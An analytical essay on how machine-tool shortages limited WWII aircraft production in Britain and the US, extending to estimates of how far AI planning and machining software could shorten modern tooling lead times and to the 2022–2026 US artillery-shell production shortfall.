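By the end of 1940 the army's programmes had received only two-thirds of the machines they wanted. After that, they received more machines each year than they newly required, so the shortfall fell from 15,000 to about 7,000 by the end of 1942. It did not disappear until 1944.

These figures are what officials requested, which could be more than the factories were ready to use. The aircraft figure for 1941 also includes machines left over from 1940 and some for the following year's bombers. But the army's shortfall at the end of 1940 was so large that inflated requests are unlikely to explain all of it, and the Oerlikon gun programme had a similar shortage a few months later.

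British monthly aircraft output fell by more than a quarter between July 1940 and January 1941 because of bombing and the hurried dispersal of factories. A shortage of new machine tools could slow growth, but it could not have caused this fall, because waiting for new tools did not reduce the number a factory already had.

### 1941: Britain's missing machines

In 1941 the supply board of the Ministry of Aircraft Production concluded that a shortage of machine tools was limiting many production schemes. In August about 7,000 machines were overdue, or about two and a half months' deliveries at that year's rate. The ministry had substantially reduced this backlog by December.

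The board's finding is the best general evidence that tools limited British aircraft production, because the board could compare one scheme with another. But the board was also competing with the army and navy for machines, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. Lord Beaverbrook, who by December was running the rival Ministry of Supply, claimed that some of the aircraft factories' new tools were lying unused and even unpacked. Both accounts may be accurate, since a factory that had received its lathes but not its grinders could be short of tools and still have some it couldn't use.

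In the summer of 1941, planners estimated that Britain's existing aircraft capacity could produce a little over 2,000 aircraft a month. They expected 2,150 with extra machine tools and extra factories for some items, such as light metals. Actual output in July was no higher than the 1,665 of a year earlier.

On these figures, the additional tools and factories would have added at most 150 aircraft a month. The industry was already falling short of its estimated capacity by more than twice that number. Part of the shortfall arose because firms were still settling into dispersed premises and some capacity had only just been completed. The estimate also covers aircraft of every size, and heavy bombers needed much more additional plant than the total suggests. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a shortage of machine tools alone was holding back British aircraft production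 in mid-1941.

Aircraft output rose strongly after the machines arrived. Measured by structural weight, monthly output grew by a third in the year to March 1942, by 60 per cent in the next year and by another third in the year after that. The number of aircraft grew much more slowly, because a growing share were heavy bombers. The fastest growth in weight came soon after the ministry's two largest years for machine-tool deliveries, 1941 and 1942, but new buildings, workers and light-alloy plants arrived over the same period, so machine tools explain only part of it.

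In a few places, the factory building was late. The government put one Bristol engine factory underground, which required at least 8,000 construction workers, who were hard to recruit and keep. The factory did not deliver an engine until September 1943, and getting its machine tools sooner would not have changed that.

### 1941: America's empty factories

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the American plants authorised since June 1940 to build combat aircraft had produced one. The main reason was that the programme had started so recently, so this is weak evidence that a shortage of tools held output back. A new assembly plant took 18 months on average from the start of construction to its first acceptable aircraft. At that pace, a plant begun in July 1940 would have reached that point in January 1942, and the government did not sign the construction contracts for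 the four big bomber assembly plants until February and March 1941.

The 18-month average includes any time that plants spent waiting for tools, but doesn't show how long they waited. For comparison with engine plants, *The Army Air Forces in World War II* gives these average times.

| Project | Months to full production |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 |
| Change of an operating plant to another type of aircraft | 28 |
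| Expansion of a plant already in production | 21 |
| New engine plant | 23 |
| Conversion of a car-engine plant to aircraft engines | About 23 |

Converting a car-engine plant took about as long as starting with an empty site, even though the company already had a building, managers and many of its workers. According to the history, this was because the special machinery took about as long to build as a new factory. This is what one would expect if machine tools determined the schedule for engine production.

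Airframe assembly plants needed far fewer machine tools than engine plants but took eight months longer to reach full production, which surprised the experts. Most of the extra time must have gone on other work, such as making jigs and dies, training a very large workforce and dealing with design changes. The comparison is imperfect because many of the new engine plants made established engines under licence, but it suggests that faster delivery of machine tools would have helped engine production more than airframe production.

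Labour in general was not scarce in the United States in 1941. Gropman, in *Industrial Mobilization*, notes that 5 million Americans were still unemployed at the end of the year. Few of them were toolmakers or experienced machinists, so factories could still be short of skilled workers, but they could find recruits to train.

The country also had many machine tools making cars. In January 1941 the Office of Production Management decided not to cut car production in the first half of the year. No car company would convert its factories and lose sales unless its competitors did the same, so the government paid for new plants and machines instead. General Echols of the Air Corps complained that General Motors, Ford and Chrysler were asking for new tools while smaller companies such as Willys-Overland and Graham-Paige had idle ones.

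The companies had said that only 10 or 15 per cent of their machine tools could be converted to munitions work, but by June 1942 about 66 per cent were in use for war production. Part of the tool shortage of 1941 therefore came from a decision about who should use the existing machines. The 66 per cent figure doesn't show how many of the tools could have made aircraft, because much of the industry's war work was trucks and other vehicles, which required little conversion.

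William Knudsen reasonably objected to cutting car production sooner. The arms orders placed so far were too small to employ all the workers and factories that a deep cut would have released, and he feared that teams of skilled workers would break up. The armed services had been slow to place orders because industry lacked capacity.

The US government restricted car production mainly to save metal. It announced a 20 per cent cut in May 1941 and agreed a 43 per cent cut with the companies in August. In 1939 the industry had used 18 per cent of the country's steel and almost 10 per cent of its aluminium. The official history says that shortages of both tools and materials were delaying munitions production by mid-1941. So materials had become a serious limit in the United States well before the tool shortage ended.

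### 1942: surpluses appear while factories still lack machines

Officials first noticed surplus machine tools in the United States in 1942. Tool builders still had over $1 billion of unfilled orders at the end of that year, so there was a shortage as well. The official air history says that by then the aircraft industry could expect to have enough plant for its goals, "if not the materials and tools". The surplus and the backlog probably consisted largely of different types of machine. Some of the orders were also for programmes that the government would soon reduce.

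Many factories were working below their capacity. In May 1942 some plants of Lockheed, Boeing and North American were running three shifts a day but only five days a week. A sixth day at the same efficiency would have given them 20 per cent more machine-hours without any new machines. To produce 20 per cent more aircraft, they would also have needed enough parts and workers, and the short week suggests that they did not have them.

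In December 1942 General Arnold estimated that the four new bomber plants were working at a fifth of capacity or less. Their contracts dated from February and March 1941. By the average times above, they should have produced their first aircraft in August or September 1942, only a few months before his estimate, and reached full output in September or October 1943. Arnold's figure is consistent with the normal growth of a new factory and doesn't prove that the country had built too many plants.

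The official history nevertheless says that late deliveries usually resulted from the failure to bring facilities into full production on schedule, not from a lack of facilities. It attributes that failure to poor management, shortages of materials and labour, and other difficulties. This judgement concerns the later part of the programme, when most of the plants existed, and should not be applied to the engine factories of 1941.

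### How components, metals and labour became limits

Factories could not finish an aircraft without a propeller and an undercarriage. In the United States, Cleveland Pneumatic Tool and Bendix made practically all the shock-absorbing struts for undercarriages and held all the patents. Early in 1940 Hamilton Standard told the Air Corps that it wanted to keep its monopoly of hydraulic propellers and was not interested in subcontracting. Officials often had to press such firms hard before they would accept new suppliers, which then needed drawings, tools and time to learn the work.

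The airframe makers also depended on car companies for large sections of their aircraft. In May 1942 the president of North American, James Kindleberger, called the car industry a "bottleneck" in the production of parts and sub-assemblies. As a competitor, he had reason to criticise it, but the two bomber plants that depended on Ford for parts were starting slowly.

British bomber factories depended even more on other firms. At the peak of Lancaster production, the assembly factories needed only a partial second shift to assemble everything their subcontractors could make in two or even three shifts. Hornby concludes that the balanced output of subcontractors set the upper limit for an aircraft factory. The output had to be balanced because extra tailplanes could not make up for a shortage of wings.

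An underused assembly hall is therefore poor evidence that machine tools were plentiful. The subcontractors were using their equipment for as many hours as they could, and giving them more machines might well have raised the output of finished aircraft. In some cases the tool shortage had moved to smaller firms, so it would not show up in a count of the main factories.

Shortages of metal were also partly due to a lack of machinery. Britain had to provide £17 million of plant at 80 or more firms to turn light alloys into sheet, castings, forgings and other forms. More than half of the demand came with the bomber programme of late 1941. Rolling mills and presses were so hard to obtain that the Machine Tool Control took charge of supplying them. An aircraft factory short of aluminium sheet in 1942 might therefore have been held up indirectly by the shortage of this machinery.

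Labour became a limit in Britain before it did in the United States. The 1941 bomber programme originally included four new heavy-bomber factories. The government dropped them mainly because it hoped to get more from second shifts, but also because it doubted that it could build and staff them within two years. Hornby believes they would have been redundant or impossible to staff by the time they were finished. More machine tools would not have kept these factories in the programme.

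By 1943 labour was often the most serious shortage in British aircraft production. Hornby argues that even then, certain key machines could have greatly increased the available workers' output. If one automatic lathe does the work of five simpler ones, a factory that can't get it needs perhaps four more operators. This would appear in the records as a labour shortage, but the factory could end it by getting either the operators or the automatic lathe.

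Supplies of ordinary machines were much better by then. The British shipyard modernisation schemes needed 1,170 machine tools, mostly standard British types. By May 1943, about six months after the schemes began to receive allocations, the yards had 580 of them. Special shipyard machines and some heavy ones were still scarce.

### 1943: more factory than the United States could fill

The surplus of machine tools in the United States had become substantial by the middle of 1943. Builders were still completing factories ordered in 1941 and 1942. The floor space of the aircraft, engine and propeller plants grew by half during 1943, from 117 million square feet in January to 175 million in December. Better production methods also raised output per square foot above what planners had expected.

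Despite the surplus, aircraft manufacturers still needed tools made for particular models. A surplus lathe from a shell factory was little help to a company that needed dies for a new wing. The Army Air Forces authorised more than $600 million of government spending on facilities in 1943 and 1944, and a large part of it paid for retooling plants and their subcontractors for newer models. Retooling a single plant could cost more than $18 million.

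By 1944 the United States could have produced more munitions than it did, but the armed services no longer wanted them. They cut the aircraft programme, and employment at plants under the Army Air Forces fell by more than 20 per cent. Unused machines in 1944 are therefore weak evidence about whether there had been enough in 1941.

*Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, a longer version of Gropman's account, argues that the United States could have produced more munitions more quickly. It blames friction in government, politics and labour relations, and notes that the last supervisory agency was not in place until May 1943, almost four years after the first. The contract dispute and the protection of car production support this view for 1940 and 1941. But better administration could not have removed the whole tool shortage, because builders still needed months to make each machine.

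### What the machine counts say

The most detailed quantitative evidence on machine tools comes from Ristuccia and Tooze's *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (2013). They compared the machines installed in German and American metalworking factories between 1930 and 1945. They used official surveys for Germany, which counted 174 types of machine, and surveys by the magazine American Machinist for the United States, which scaled up the returns from a large sample of firms. They matched the machine types across the two countries and compared the numbers with output and employment.

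The number of machines of the types compared in American factories rose 61 per cent, from about 941,000 at the start of 1940 to 1,518,000 at the start of 1945. One index of metalworking output rose 4.6-fold between 1939 and 1944, so output per machine nearly tripled.

To divide the growth among its causes, Ristuccia and Tooze used a standard formula:

growth in output = 0.3 × growth in machines + 0.7 × growth in labour + the remainder

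The remainder is called total factor productivity, and it covers everything that the counts of machines and workers leave out. Between 1929 and 1944 American output grew by 282 per cent, the number of machines by 36 per cent and labour by 133 per cent. Additional machines thus account for about 4 per cent of the growth, labour for 33 per cent and the remainder for 63 per cent. Valuing the machines at wartime prices instead of counting them raises their share to 6 per cent at most. (The article also has a calculation for 1939–44, but it appears to repeat the output growth for 1929–44 by mistake, so the longer period is safer.)

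The formula includes the number of machines but not the hours they ran, which may be partly why machine tools appear almost irrelevant here. If the average machine went from one shift to two, its output could double with no better technology, and the gain would be counted as productivity. For example, a second shift on every machine would explain a factor of two in the near-tripling since 1939, leaving a factor of about 1.4 for better tooling, longer production runs and practice.

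The formula also assumes that extra labour can make up for a lack of machines. That is a fair approximation for a whole industry over 15 years, but not for a single factory that is short of one essential type of machine, such as gear grinders.

Ristuccia and Tooze recognise this problem and pick out "bottleneck tools", the types whose numbers grew about as fast as output or faster.

| Type | Growth in number, 1940–45 | Number in 1945 |
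|---|---|---|
| Thread grinders | 7.8-fold | 5,941 |
| Honing and lapping machines | 6.7-fold | 16,134 |
| Gear shapers | 6.7-fold | 12,367 |
| Precision boring machines | 6.3-fold | 15,636 |
| Centreless grinders | 4.8-fold | 14,769 |
| Internal grinders | 4.4-fold | 27,077 |
| Duplicating milling machines | 4.1-fold | 13,562 |
| Bevel-gear generators | 3.6-fold | 7,193 |

These eight types grew from about 22,000 machines to 113,000. (The list they come from also includes some 205,000 welding and cutting machines.) The eight types made up only 7 per cent of the American stock in 1945 and about a sixth of the machines added since 1940. Most of these types finish bores, threads and gears to fine limits, work that aero-engines require a lot of.

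This is good evidence, but not proof, that a fairly small group of machines determined how fast production could grow, because the authors chose the types by their growth. A type that factories badly needed but could not get would have grown slowly and been left off the list.

The German record shows that a country could accumulate a great many machine tools without removing its bottlenecks. By 1945 Germany had 47 per cent more machines per worker than the United States, including nearly three times as many ordinary engine lathes, yet its metalworking output had grown somewhat less than American output since 1929. It had fewer than a third as many multiple-spindle automatics per worker, probably because its industry could not get enough of them. Bombing and forced labour also reduced German efficiency, so the machines explain only part of the difference.

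### Did pressure make up for missing capacity?

In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2024) used archival production records to study how individual American aircraft plants responded when wartime demand for their type of aircraft rose. Busy or well-run plants might have attracted more orders, so he relied on changes in demand caused by shifts in military strategy. Productivity rose after demand increased, and the gains were concentrated in plants already close to capacity. These plants improved their methods, sent more work to outside firms and reduced absenteeism.

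The result implies that a shortage of capacity reduced output by less than a simple count of missing machines would suggest. A plant that needed 100 more machines and got 50 could make up part of the difference by changing how it worked. But all these plants were already producing aircraft, so the study provides little evidence about a new engine factory that could not make its first crankshaft because it lacked a grinder. Sending work to another firm also helps only if that firm has the machines.

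The economist Alexander Field takes a less favourable view of the war's effect on productivity. In *The impact of the Second World War on US productivity growth* (2008), he compared 1929–41 with 1941–48 and found that productivity grew faster before the United States entered the war. He later argued that manufacturing productivity fell during the war, as factories switched suddenly to unfamiliar products and suffered from shortages and hoarding.

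Ristuccia and Tooze attribute the difference between their results and Field's to scope and dates. They studied only metalworking and stopped at the wartime peak, while Field studied the wider economy and chose periods that leave the peak out. American metalworking output fell by a quarter between 1944 and 1945, so the choice of final year greatly affects the results.

The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. A car factory could lose efficiency when it stopped making cars, spend a year retooling, and then become very efficient at making engines. The periods Field chose give more weight to the efficiency lost in changing over, while those Ristuccia and Tooze chose give more weight to the results once the new production was running. If Field is right, much of the efficiency lost during mobilisation was lost in changing what existing factories made, and delivering general-purpose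 machines faster would have prevented only some of that loss.

### The Korean War shortage

The United States had another machine-tool shortage within five years of the end of the war. When fighting began in Korea in June 1950, the government had recent experience with priorities and pool orders, and many of the same companies still built machine tools. But their sales had collapsed in the post-war slump, so they had to recruit and train a workforce again. Experience with pool orders also didn't show officials which machines factories would want a year later, as the cancelled order for Bullard lathes demonstrated.

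## How much of the lead time is thinking and how much is making

If thinking took up 40 per cent of an 18-month wait for a tooled factory, AI that did all of it instantly would still leave nearly 11 months. The wartime share is unknown and must have varied between programmes. In tests from 2025 and 2026, AI systems planned machining work in minutes. But the American effort to make more artillery shells after 2022 fell short mainly because factory equipment did not work as planned.

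### Thinking, making and getting permission

The steps in tooling a factory fall into three groups.

| Kind of work | Steps | A wartime example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Forecasting demand, planning processes, designing tools, programming machines, scheduling | Ford redrew the whole B-24 before it could design the tools |
| Physical | Casting, cutting, heat treatment, transport, installation, trial runs | A machine tool usually took 6 to 12 months to build |
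| Institutional | Contracts, priorities, approvals | A dispute over profits probably delayed American tool orders by two months in 1940 |

Programming is largely new since the war. In 1942 a skilled setter adjusted many machines by hand before a run. Today a computer program controls the cutter's path on most precision machines, so part of the setter's manual work is now done at a desk.

Much of any lead time is spent waiting in a queue, and it makes sense to classify that wait by what is scarce, so that waiting for a draughtsman counts as thinking and waiting for a foundry counts as making. The nine months of orders that American tool builders held in December 1942 were mostly a queue for physical capacity, although officials decided whose orders were filled first.

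Some approvals also involve a lot of thinking. When engineers at Britain's Machine Tool Control checked whether a firm had asked for the right machine, they were doing process planning. AI could speed up that kind of check, but it could not settle whether the army or the navy should have the machine, because that depends on what a government wants.

### Was the toolmaker's skill in the head or the hands?

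A fitter scraping a lathe bed flat was thinking and making at once, because he judged each cut from the dye marks. People who think this skill is mostly judgement will expect AI to take it over once a robot can hold the scraper. Others think it is mostly touch, which the fitter learned through years of practice and could not have written down.

The share of lead time spent thinking depends heavily on how hand fitting is classified. Suppose an 18-month chain of steps contains 7.2 months of planning and design and 3 months of hand fitting. Thinking is 40 per cent of the chain if fitting counts as making and 57 per cent if it counts as thinking. Neither figure is quite right, because fitting requires judgement, but even a robot with perfect judgement would need time to move the scraper and take new readings.

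Robots are getting better at learning manual tasks. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI agents improve a robot's control software through trials on real hardware. For one task, fastening a zip tie, people supplied a few minutes of labelled successes and failures and set targets for accuracy and speed. An agent then wrote the camera test that checks whether the tie is fastened. Scraping might suit this approach, since the dye makes high spots visible to a camera. But unlike fastening a zip tie, which either succeeds or fails, scraping removes a few thousandths of a millimetre at a time, and one stroke that goes too deep can mean scraping the whole surface again.

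Toolmakers need less hand skill than they did in 1942 because computer-controlled machines do more of the accurate work. But machine tool builders still need experienced technicians for assembly and testing, according to *Machine Tools*, a study of the industry (Landau-Taylor and Dixon-Luinenburg, 2020).

### What faster thinking saves

Let T be the lead time, s the cognitive share of the longest chain of steps, and k the number of times faster that AI does the cognitive steps. If everything else takes as long as before, the new lead time is

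T' = T[(1 − s) + s/k]

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. If T is 18 months and s is 40 per cent, thinking takes 7.2 months and the other steps take 10.8. AI that is ten times faster cuts the thinking to about three weeks and the total to 11.5 months, and infinitely fast AI would save only those remaining three weeks.

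| Cognitive share, s | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.2 months | 14.8 months | 14.4 months |
| 40% | 14.4 | 11.5 | 10.8 |
| 60% | 12.6 | 8.3 | 7.2 |
| 80% | 10.8 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

The wartime record isn't enough to determine s. A builder already had drawings for a standard lathe, so thinking must have taken up only a small part of the months needed to make one. At the other extreme, the War Office took about two years to go from general-purpose lathes to ordering a full set of special shell-making machines, and much of that time was spent on design. Nobody recorded when the drawings were finished for the five programmes compared earlier, so their shares can't be calculated either.

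Hours of work are a poor guide to s. Most of the half a million hours spent on drawings for a large bomber overlapped with toolmaking and may have added only a few months to the schedule.

The formula can also overstate the saving, because another chain of steps may become the longest. If the building takes 14 months and involves little thinking, instant thinking in the 40 per cent case saves 4 months instead of 7.2.

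On the other hand, the formula assumes that better thinking leaves the physical steps unchanged, which is too pessimistic. If p is the physical share of the chain, i the institutional share and r the fraction of the physical time that remains, then

T' = T(s/k + rp + i)

Suppose, using invented shares, that the 18 months are 40 per cent thinking, 45 per cent physical work and 15 per cent institutional delay. If thinking became instant, the lead time would fall to 10.8 months. If good planning also removed a quarter of the physical time, it would fall to 8.8 months, and halving the institutional delay as well would bring it to 7.4. It therefore matters whether AI can reduce the amount of physical work.

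### AI-written machining programs

To cut a part on a computer-controlled machine, a programmer chooses the operations, the cutters, the speeds and the sides to cut from, and generates the cutter paths. *MillBill* (2026) describes a system that does all of this. A fairly small language model, which a company could run on its own computers, revises a standard machining plan. Conventional software turns the plan into cutter paths, simulates the cut and reports any errors, and the model can then change the plan.

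The researchers tested it on 100 parts from a public library and compared it with leading general-purpose models that wrote their own code. All the results come from simulated cuts.

| System | Surface within 0.1 mm of the design | Surface cut too deep | Surface with metal left on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MillBill | 97.4% | 0.54% | 2.1% |
| MillBill without its language model | 97.0% | 0.77% | 2.2% |
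| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 1.50% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.0% | 4.76% | 12.3% |

MillBill took an average of 16 minutes per part. General-purpose models have also improved quickly. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier tests in which GPT-4 could manage only simple operations such as drilling.

The comparison favours MillBill somewhat, because it could revise its plan after seeing the simulated errors and the two general models could not. MillBill scored 95.6 per cent on its first attempt, only slightly better than GPT-6 Astra. Its language model added just 0.4 percentage points to what the rest of the system achieved alone. Most of MillBill's performance therefore came from geometry software and standard rules, which a factory could use without waiting for better language models.

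The score of 97.4 per cent is a share of the surface, not of usable parts. A crankshaft is scrap if the remaining 2.6 per cent includes a bearing surface. Engine bearings also need much finer limits than 0.1 mm, and at 0.05 mm MillBill's score fell to 89.3 per cent, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 90.2.

The simulation does not model how the part is clamped, how far the cutter bends or how quickly it wears, and it does not check screw threads, so a real cut could still go wrong. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) warns that even a sound program can cause a collision if someone has changed the fixture or the size of the metal block, and it calls for a separate check before the machine runs. *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* (2025) points out that a language model reading only the program can't compare it with what the machine is doing.

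Even with these limits, the time saved could be large for a factory that needs thousands of tools. At 16 minutes per program, one such system would take 224 days to write programs for 20,000 different tools, the upper end of what a wartime British airframe needed at two tools per part. A wartime firm could not copy an experienced jig draughtsman, but ten copies of the system could finish the work in about three weeks.

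Faster programming would not make the tools ready much sooner if other steps took most of the time. Suppose a fixture takes ten working days, two for programming and eight for getting the steel, cutting it, hardening it and inspecting the result. Reducing the programming to 16 minutes brings the total to just over eight days.

### Fixture design and fewer trials

There is less evidence on whether AI can design the fixtures themselves. *OfficeTown* (2026), a set of simulated workplaces for testing AI agents, includes a task to design two different clamping fixtures for a given part. The agent must supply editable models, calculations and a technical note, which evaluators mark against 18 criteria. The files don't specify whether the fixture may locate the part by its pin holes, a question a draughtsman would normally settle by asking someone.

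The task is realistic in that respect, but the load and friction figures are invented and nobody has to build the fixture. A good score would show that an agent can produce a plausible design. A factory would still have to use the fixture on a real machine to find out whether the part slips or bends in the clamp.

Better design could save more time by reducing the number of trials than by finishing the drawings sooner. Suppose a die needs four trials, and each takes three weeks because toolmakers must correct the steel, set up the press again and measure new parts. If software predicted accurately enough how the metal would spring back to halve the number of trials, it would save six weeks.

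*JARVIS* (2026) describes an AI agent that designs, builds and tests circuit boards. The agent rehearsed a complete build in a simulation of its equipment and corrected the defects it found before using any materials. When it built a real board, cooling the equipment after each heating took nearly half of the run. The agent suggested blowing air over the equipment. If that halved the cooling time, the run would be nearly a quarter shorter, but someone would first have to fit a fan.

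Circuit boards involve much smaller forces than forging dies. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) is closer to toolmaking in that respect, because its agents simulate how a part bends and strains under load. They redesigned a stent, a mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open, using the detailed results to decide what to change. Conventional optimising software generally works from a single score or needs a person to choose which features it may alter.

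The starting design was a published research stent, so the agents may not be able to improve a good commercial one. They may also have relied partly on what they already knew about stents, rather than on the simulations. When the researchers shuffled the simulation results in a small control test, the agent's main reinforcement did not move to the places that now appeared most strained. Prior knowledge would still be useful for familiar products, but less so for a new die whose faults nobody has seen before.

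### Making parts with fewer dies

Incremental forming lets a factory avoid some dies. A small tool follows a programmed path and presses a metal sheet into shape little by little. *Evaluation of Incremental Forming of Sheet Metal with a Negative Die* (2025) explains that the simplest version needs no special die, so a factory can change to a new part quickly, but the sheet springs back more and ends up less accurate. Supporting the sheet with a full die makes it much more precise, but costs more and takes longer.

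British aircraft makers faced a similar choice between steel dies and quick zinc ones. Incremental forming suits short runs because the tool has to travel over the whole sheet for each part, while a press forms a part in one stroke. A factory could use incremental forming for the first aircraft while toolmakers prepared steel dies for the rest. AI could help by planning a tool path that allows for spring-back, though the factory would still need to measure trial parts.

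Printing can also save time on large fixtures. In 2016 Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee printed a 17.5-foot tool to hold an aircraft wing skin while Boeing trimmed and drilled it. Printing took about 30 hours, whereas Boeing said a supplier took about three months to deliver the usual metal tool. The three months probably include time in the supplier's queue, and the 30 hours leave out design, finishing and testing, but the gap is so large that printing must still have saved a good deal of time. The tool was plastic reinforced with carbon fibre, which is strong enough to hold a wing skin but not to forge a crankshaft.

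### Idle machines, robots and earlier orders

A machine that runs for one 40-hour shift a week is idle for most of the week. If a robot loaded and unloaded it for another 60 hours, the machine could do two and a half times as much work, with no need to build a second one. AMT, the American machine-tool trade association, says the rising average value of orders points to more demand for automation, at a time when manufacturers are short of nearly half a million workers.

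General Dynamics' artillery-shell factory at Mesquite, near Dallas, had much less success with robots. According to former workers quoted in ProPublica's *Fiasco in the Factory* (2026), robot arms there dropped blocks of steel and smashed into the machines they were serving. Some of the arms caught fire while moving steel at 1,800 degrees, and one fire put a robot out of use for a week. General Dynamics says the article fundamentally mischaracterises the facts.

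Mesquite is weak evidence against robots in general, because the robots there were handling red-hot steel on a production line with many other faults. Loading cold parts into a lathe is an easier job. But a robot also needs a gripper, fixtures and trial runs of its own, so a factory has to do more tooling before it can run unattended.

Placing orders earlier could save more time than any of this. Pool orders depended on forecasts of how many machines of each type the programmes would need, and in 1940 British departments took about six months to produce these forecasts. Given a draft engine design, today's software could plan the machining and add up the hours for each type of machine, perhaps in days.

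If that had let Britain order its machines four months sooner, they could have arrived up to four months sooner, provided the builders had the capacity to start them. Faster thinking would then have shortened the wait for the machines, though not the time needed to make them. But no software could have predicted in 1940 that the government would adopt a new bomber programme at the end of 1941. The cancelled order for 757 Bullard lathes in the Korean War also shows how expensive an early order can be when the programme changes.

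### How long machine tools take to get now

American orders for machine tools reached $2.77 billion from January to May 2026, 31.9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to American Machinist's *Machine Tool Demand Up +30% YTD*. Customers ordered 1,922 machines in May. In Japan, orders in June were 52.8 per cent higher than a year before, which TWBS's *Machinery Orders Run 32% Ahead of 2025, but Shipments Cannot Keep Up* attributes largely to new semiconductor plants and data centres.

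Shipments did not grow in the same way over the summer. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Manufacturers' Value of Shipments* (2026) lists about $2.95 billion of metalworking machinery in May and $2.93 billion in September, with little change in between. This category is much broader than machine tools because it also includes dies and fixtures, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give the backlog.

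TWBS says that builders are receiving orders faster than they can ship machines, and that buyers now wait weeks or months between deciding to invest and having a machine in use. TWBS is the newsletter of an equipment vendor, which has an interest in getting customers to order early, but the claim is plausible. If orders ran 30 per cent above shipments for six months, builders would build up 1.8 months of extra work, and a new customer would wait that much longer.

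Lead times vary too much across the industry for a single figure to mean much. A dealer may have a common machine in stock, but a builder has to design a special one before making it. Shortages of components can also delay many builders at once. Landau-Taylor and Dixon-Luinenburg found that no company had even 5 per cent of the world machine-tool market, but that far fewer firms made some essential parts, such as motion controllers. Even if AI could design a new machine overnight, a builder short of controllers would still have to wait for them.

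Complete production lines take much longer than single machines. In 2026 the US Army planned for other suppliers to make 9,000 shell bodies a month that Mesquite would not make. It expected those suppliers to be ready by December 2028, more than two years later. That period includes time for buildings and contracts as well as machinery, but it is about as long as it took to bring a new American engine plant to full production in the Second World War.

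### The shortage of 155 mm shells

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US Army set out to raise its production of 155 mm artillery shells from 14,000 a month to 100,000 by October 2025. By March 2026, production had reached 36,000 a month. The Pentagon's inspector general examined the shortfall in *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026).

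One set of factories forges and machines the steel shell bodies, and another fills them with explosive. Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026) quotes the inspector general calling the bodies "the limiting factor" for reaching the production goal. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the figures for each factory that makes the bodies.

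| Factory | Planned shell bodies a month | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | About 46,000 |

The factories could therefore make about 10,000 more bodies a month than the Army was turning into finished shells. The extra bodies may still have been on their way to the filling plants, or the two figures may measure different things. But Altman (2026) reports in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* that the filling plants had also missed their target. So body production was probably the limit on reaching 100,000 shells a month, while filling may have been holding output down to 36,000.

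Mesquite accounts for nearly half of the total shortfall. In November 2022 the Army awarded General Dynamics the first contract for the plant, which was to use machinery from Repkon, a Turkish company. The plant opened 18 months later, in May 2024. By March 2026, 40 months after the contract, it had not made one shell body that met the specification. Ford was building bombers faster than planned 40 months after the decision to use Willow Run.

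The Army chose Repkon's machinery because it was already available, and officials expected adapting it to be faster than ordering equipment designed for the shell they wanted, the M795. But Repkon had designed the production line for an older and slightly smaller shell, the M107. ProPublica reports that the newer shell used a steel the line had never processed, and that neither the Army nor General Dynamics saw a full line in operation before buying three.

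The machine that stretched the steel often cracked it, according to former workers, and the presses misshaped nearly every shell. The Army halted work on two of the three lines in August 2025. In June 2026 Bloomberg Government's *General Dynamics Will Spend $200 Million to Reboot Ammo Plant* reported that General Dynamics would end its partnership with Repkon and put its own money into the plant. The inspector general found that the Army had spent $469 million, a figure also reported in CBS News' *Defense watchdog finds new 155mm artillery plant failed to produce parts*. The Army later put its spending at $533 million.

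The faults were physical, but the main mistake was the decision to ship the machinery to Texas before finding out whether it could form the new steel. The Army says that formal testing was impossible until all the machinery was installed. A smaller trial in Turkey of the most doubtful step, using the right steel, might still have been possible, and it could have saved years while taking only weeks or months.

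AI might have helped by simulating how the new steel would behave, but it would have needed data on the machines. Repkon would not let its customers inspect working lines, and former workers say it later refused to answer most questions about its key machine. Repkon therefore held much of the missing information, and more computing power would not have made the company share it.

The contract stage was quick. In December 2022 Congress suspended the usual competition rules for Ukraine-related work and let companies start before agreeing final terms. The War Department took less risk in August 1940, when it let aircraft firms buy tooling before contract, because established aircraft makers were mostly ordering equipment for methods they understood. In 2022 the Army was buying a process that nobody had tried on the M795, and skipping a review would save no time if that review would have found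 a problem.

The Army's contracting office disputes some of the criticism. It says it had the necessary approvals, the existing contract covered the work, and nobody told it of any concerns about the choice. General Dynamics also had 20 years of experience making these shells. Mesquite doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because Scranton, an old plant with long-established methods, was 20,000 shells a month short after problems upgrading its equipment.

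Production can grow faster. According to *Новий завод Rheinmetall вже передав Україні десятки тисяч 155-мм снарядів*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the German arms maker Rheinmetall made tens of thousands of 155 mm shells for Ukraine at a new plant in Unterlüß in less than a year and planned to reach 350,000 a year in 2027. That planned rate is about 29,000 a month, close to Mesquite's original target. Most of the planned increase had not yet happened, but the plant was already making usable shells and Mesquite was not.

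Other American ammunition programmes have also done badly. Peck (2026), in *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell*, reports that the contractor had delivered only 1.5 per cent of the shells due between 2021 and 2026. That figure shows how late the programme is, but we would need the dates of its designs, machines and tests to know where the time went.

### What would set the pace of an AI-run effort?

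Some people expect AI to shorten the whole chain. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call this view technological determinism. They say many AI chief executives express it, for example when they predict a century of progress within a few years. The paper criticises the view, so its supporters might describe it differently.

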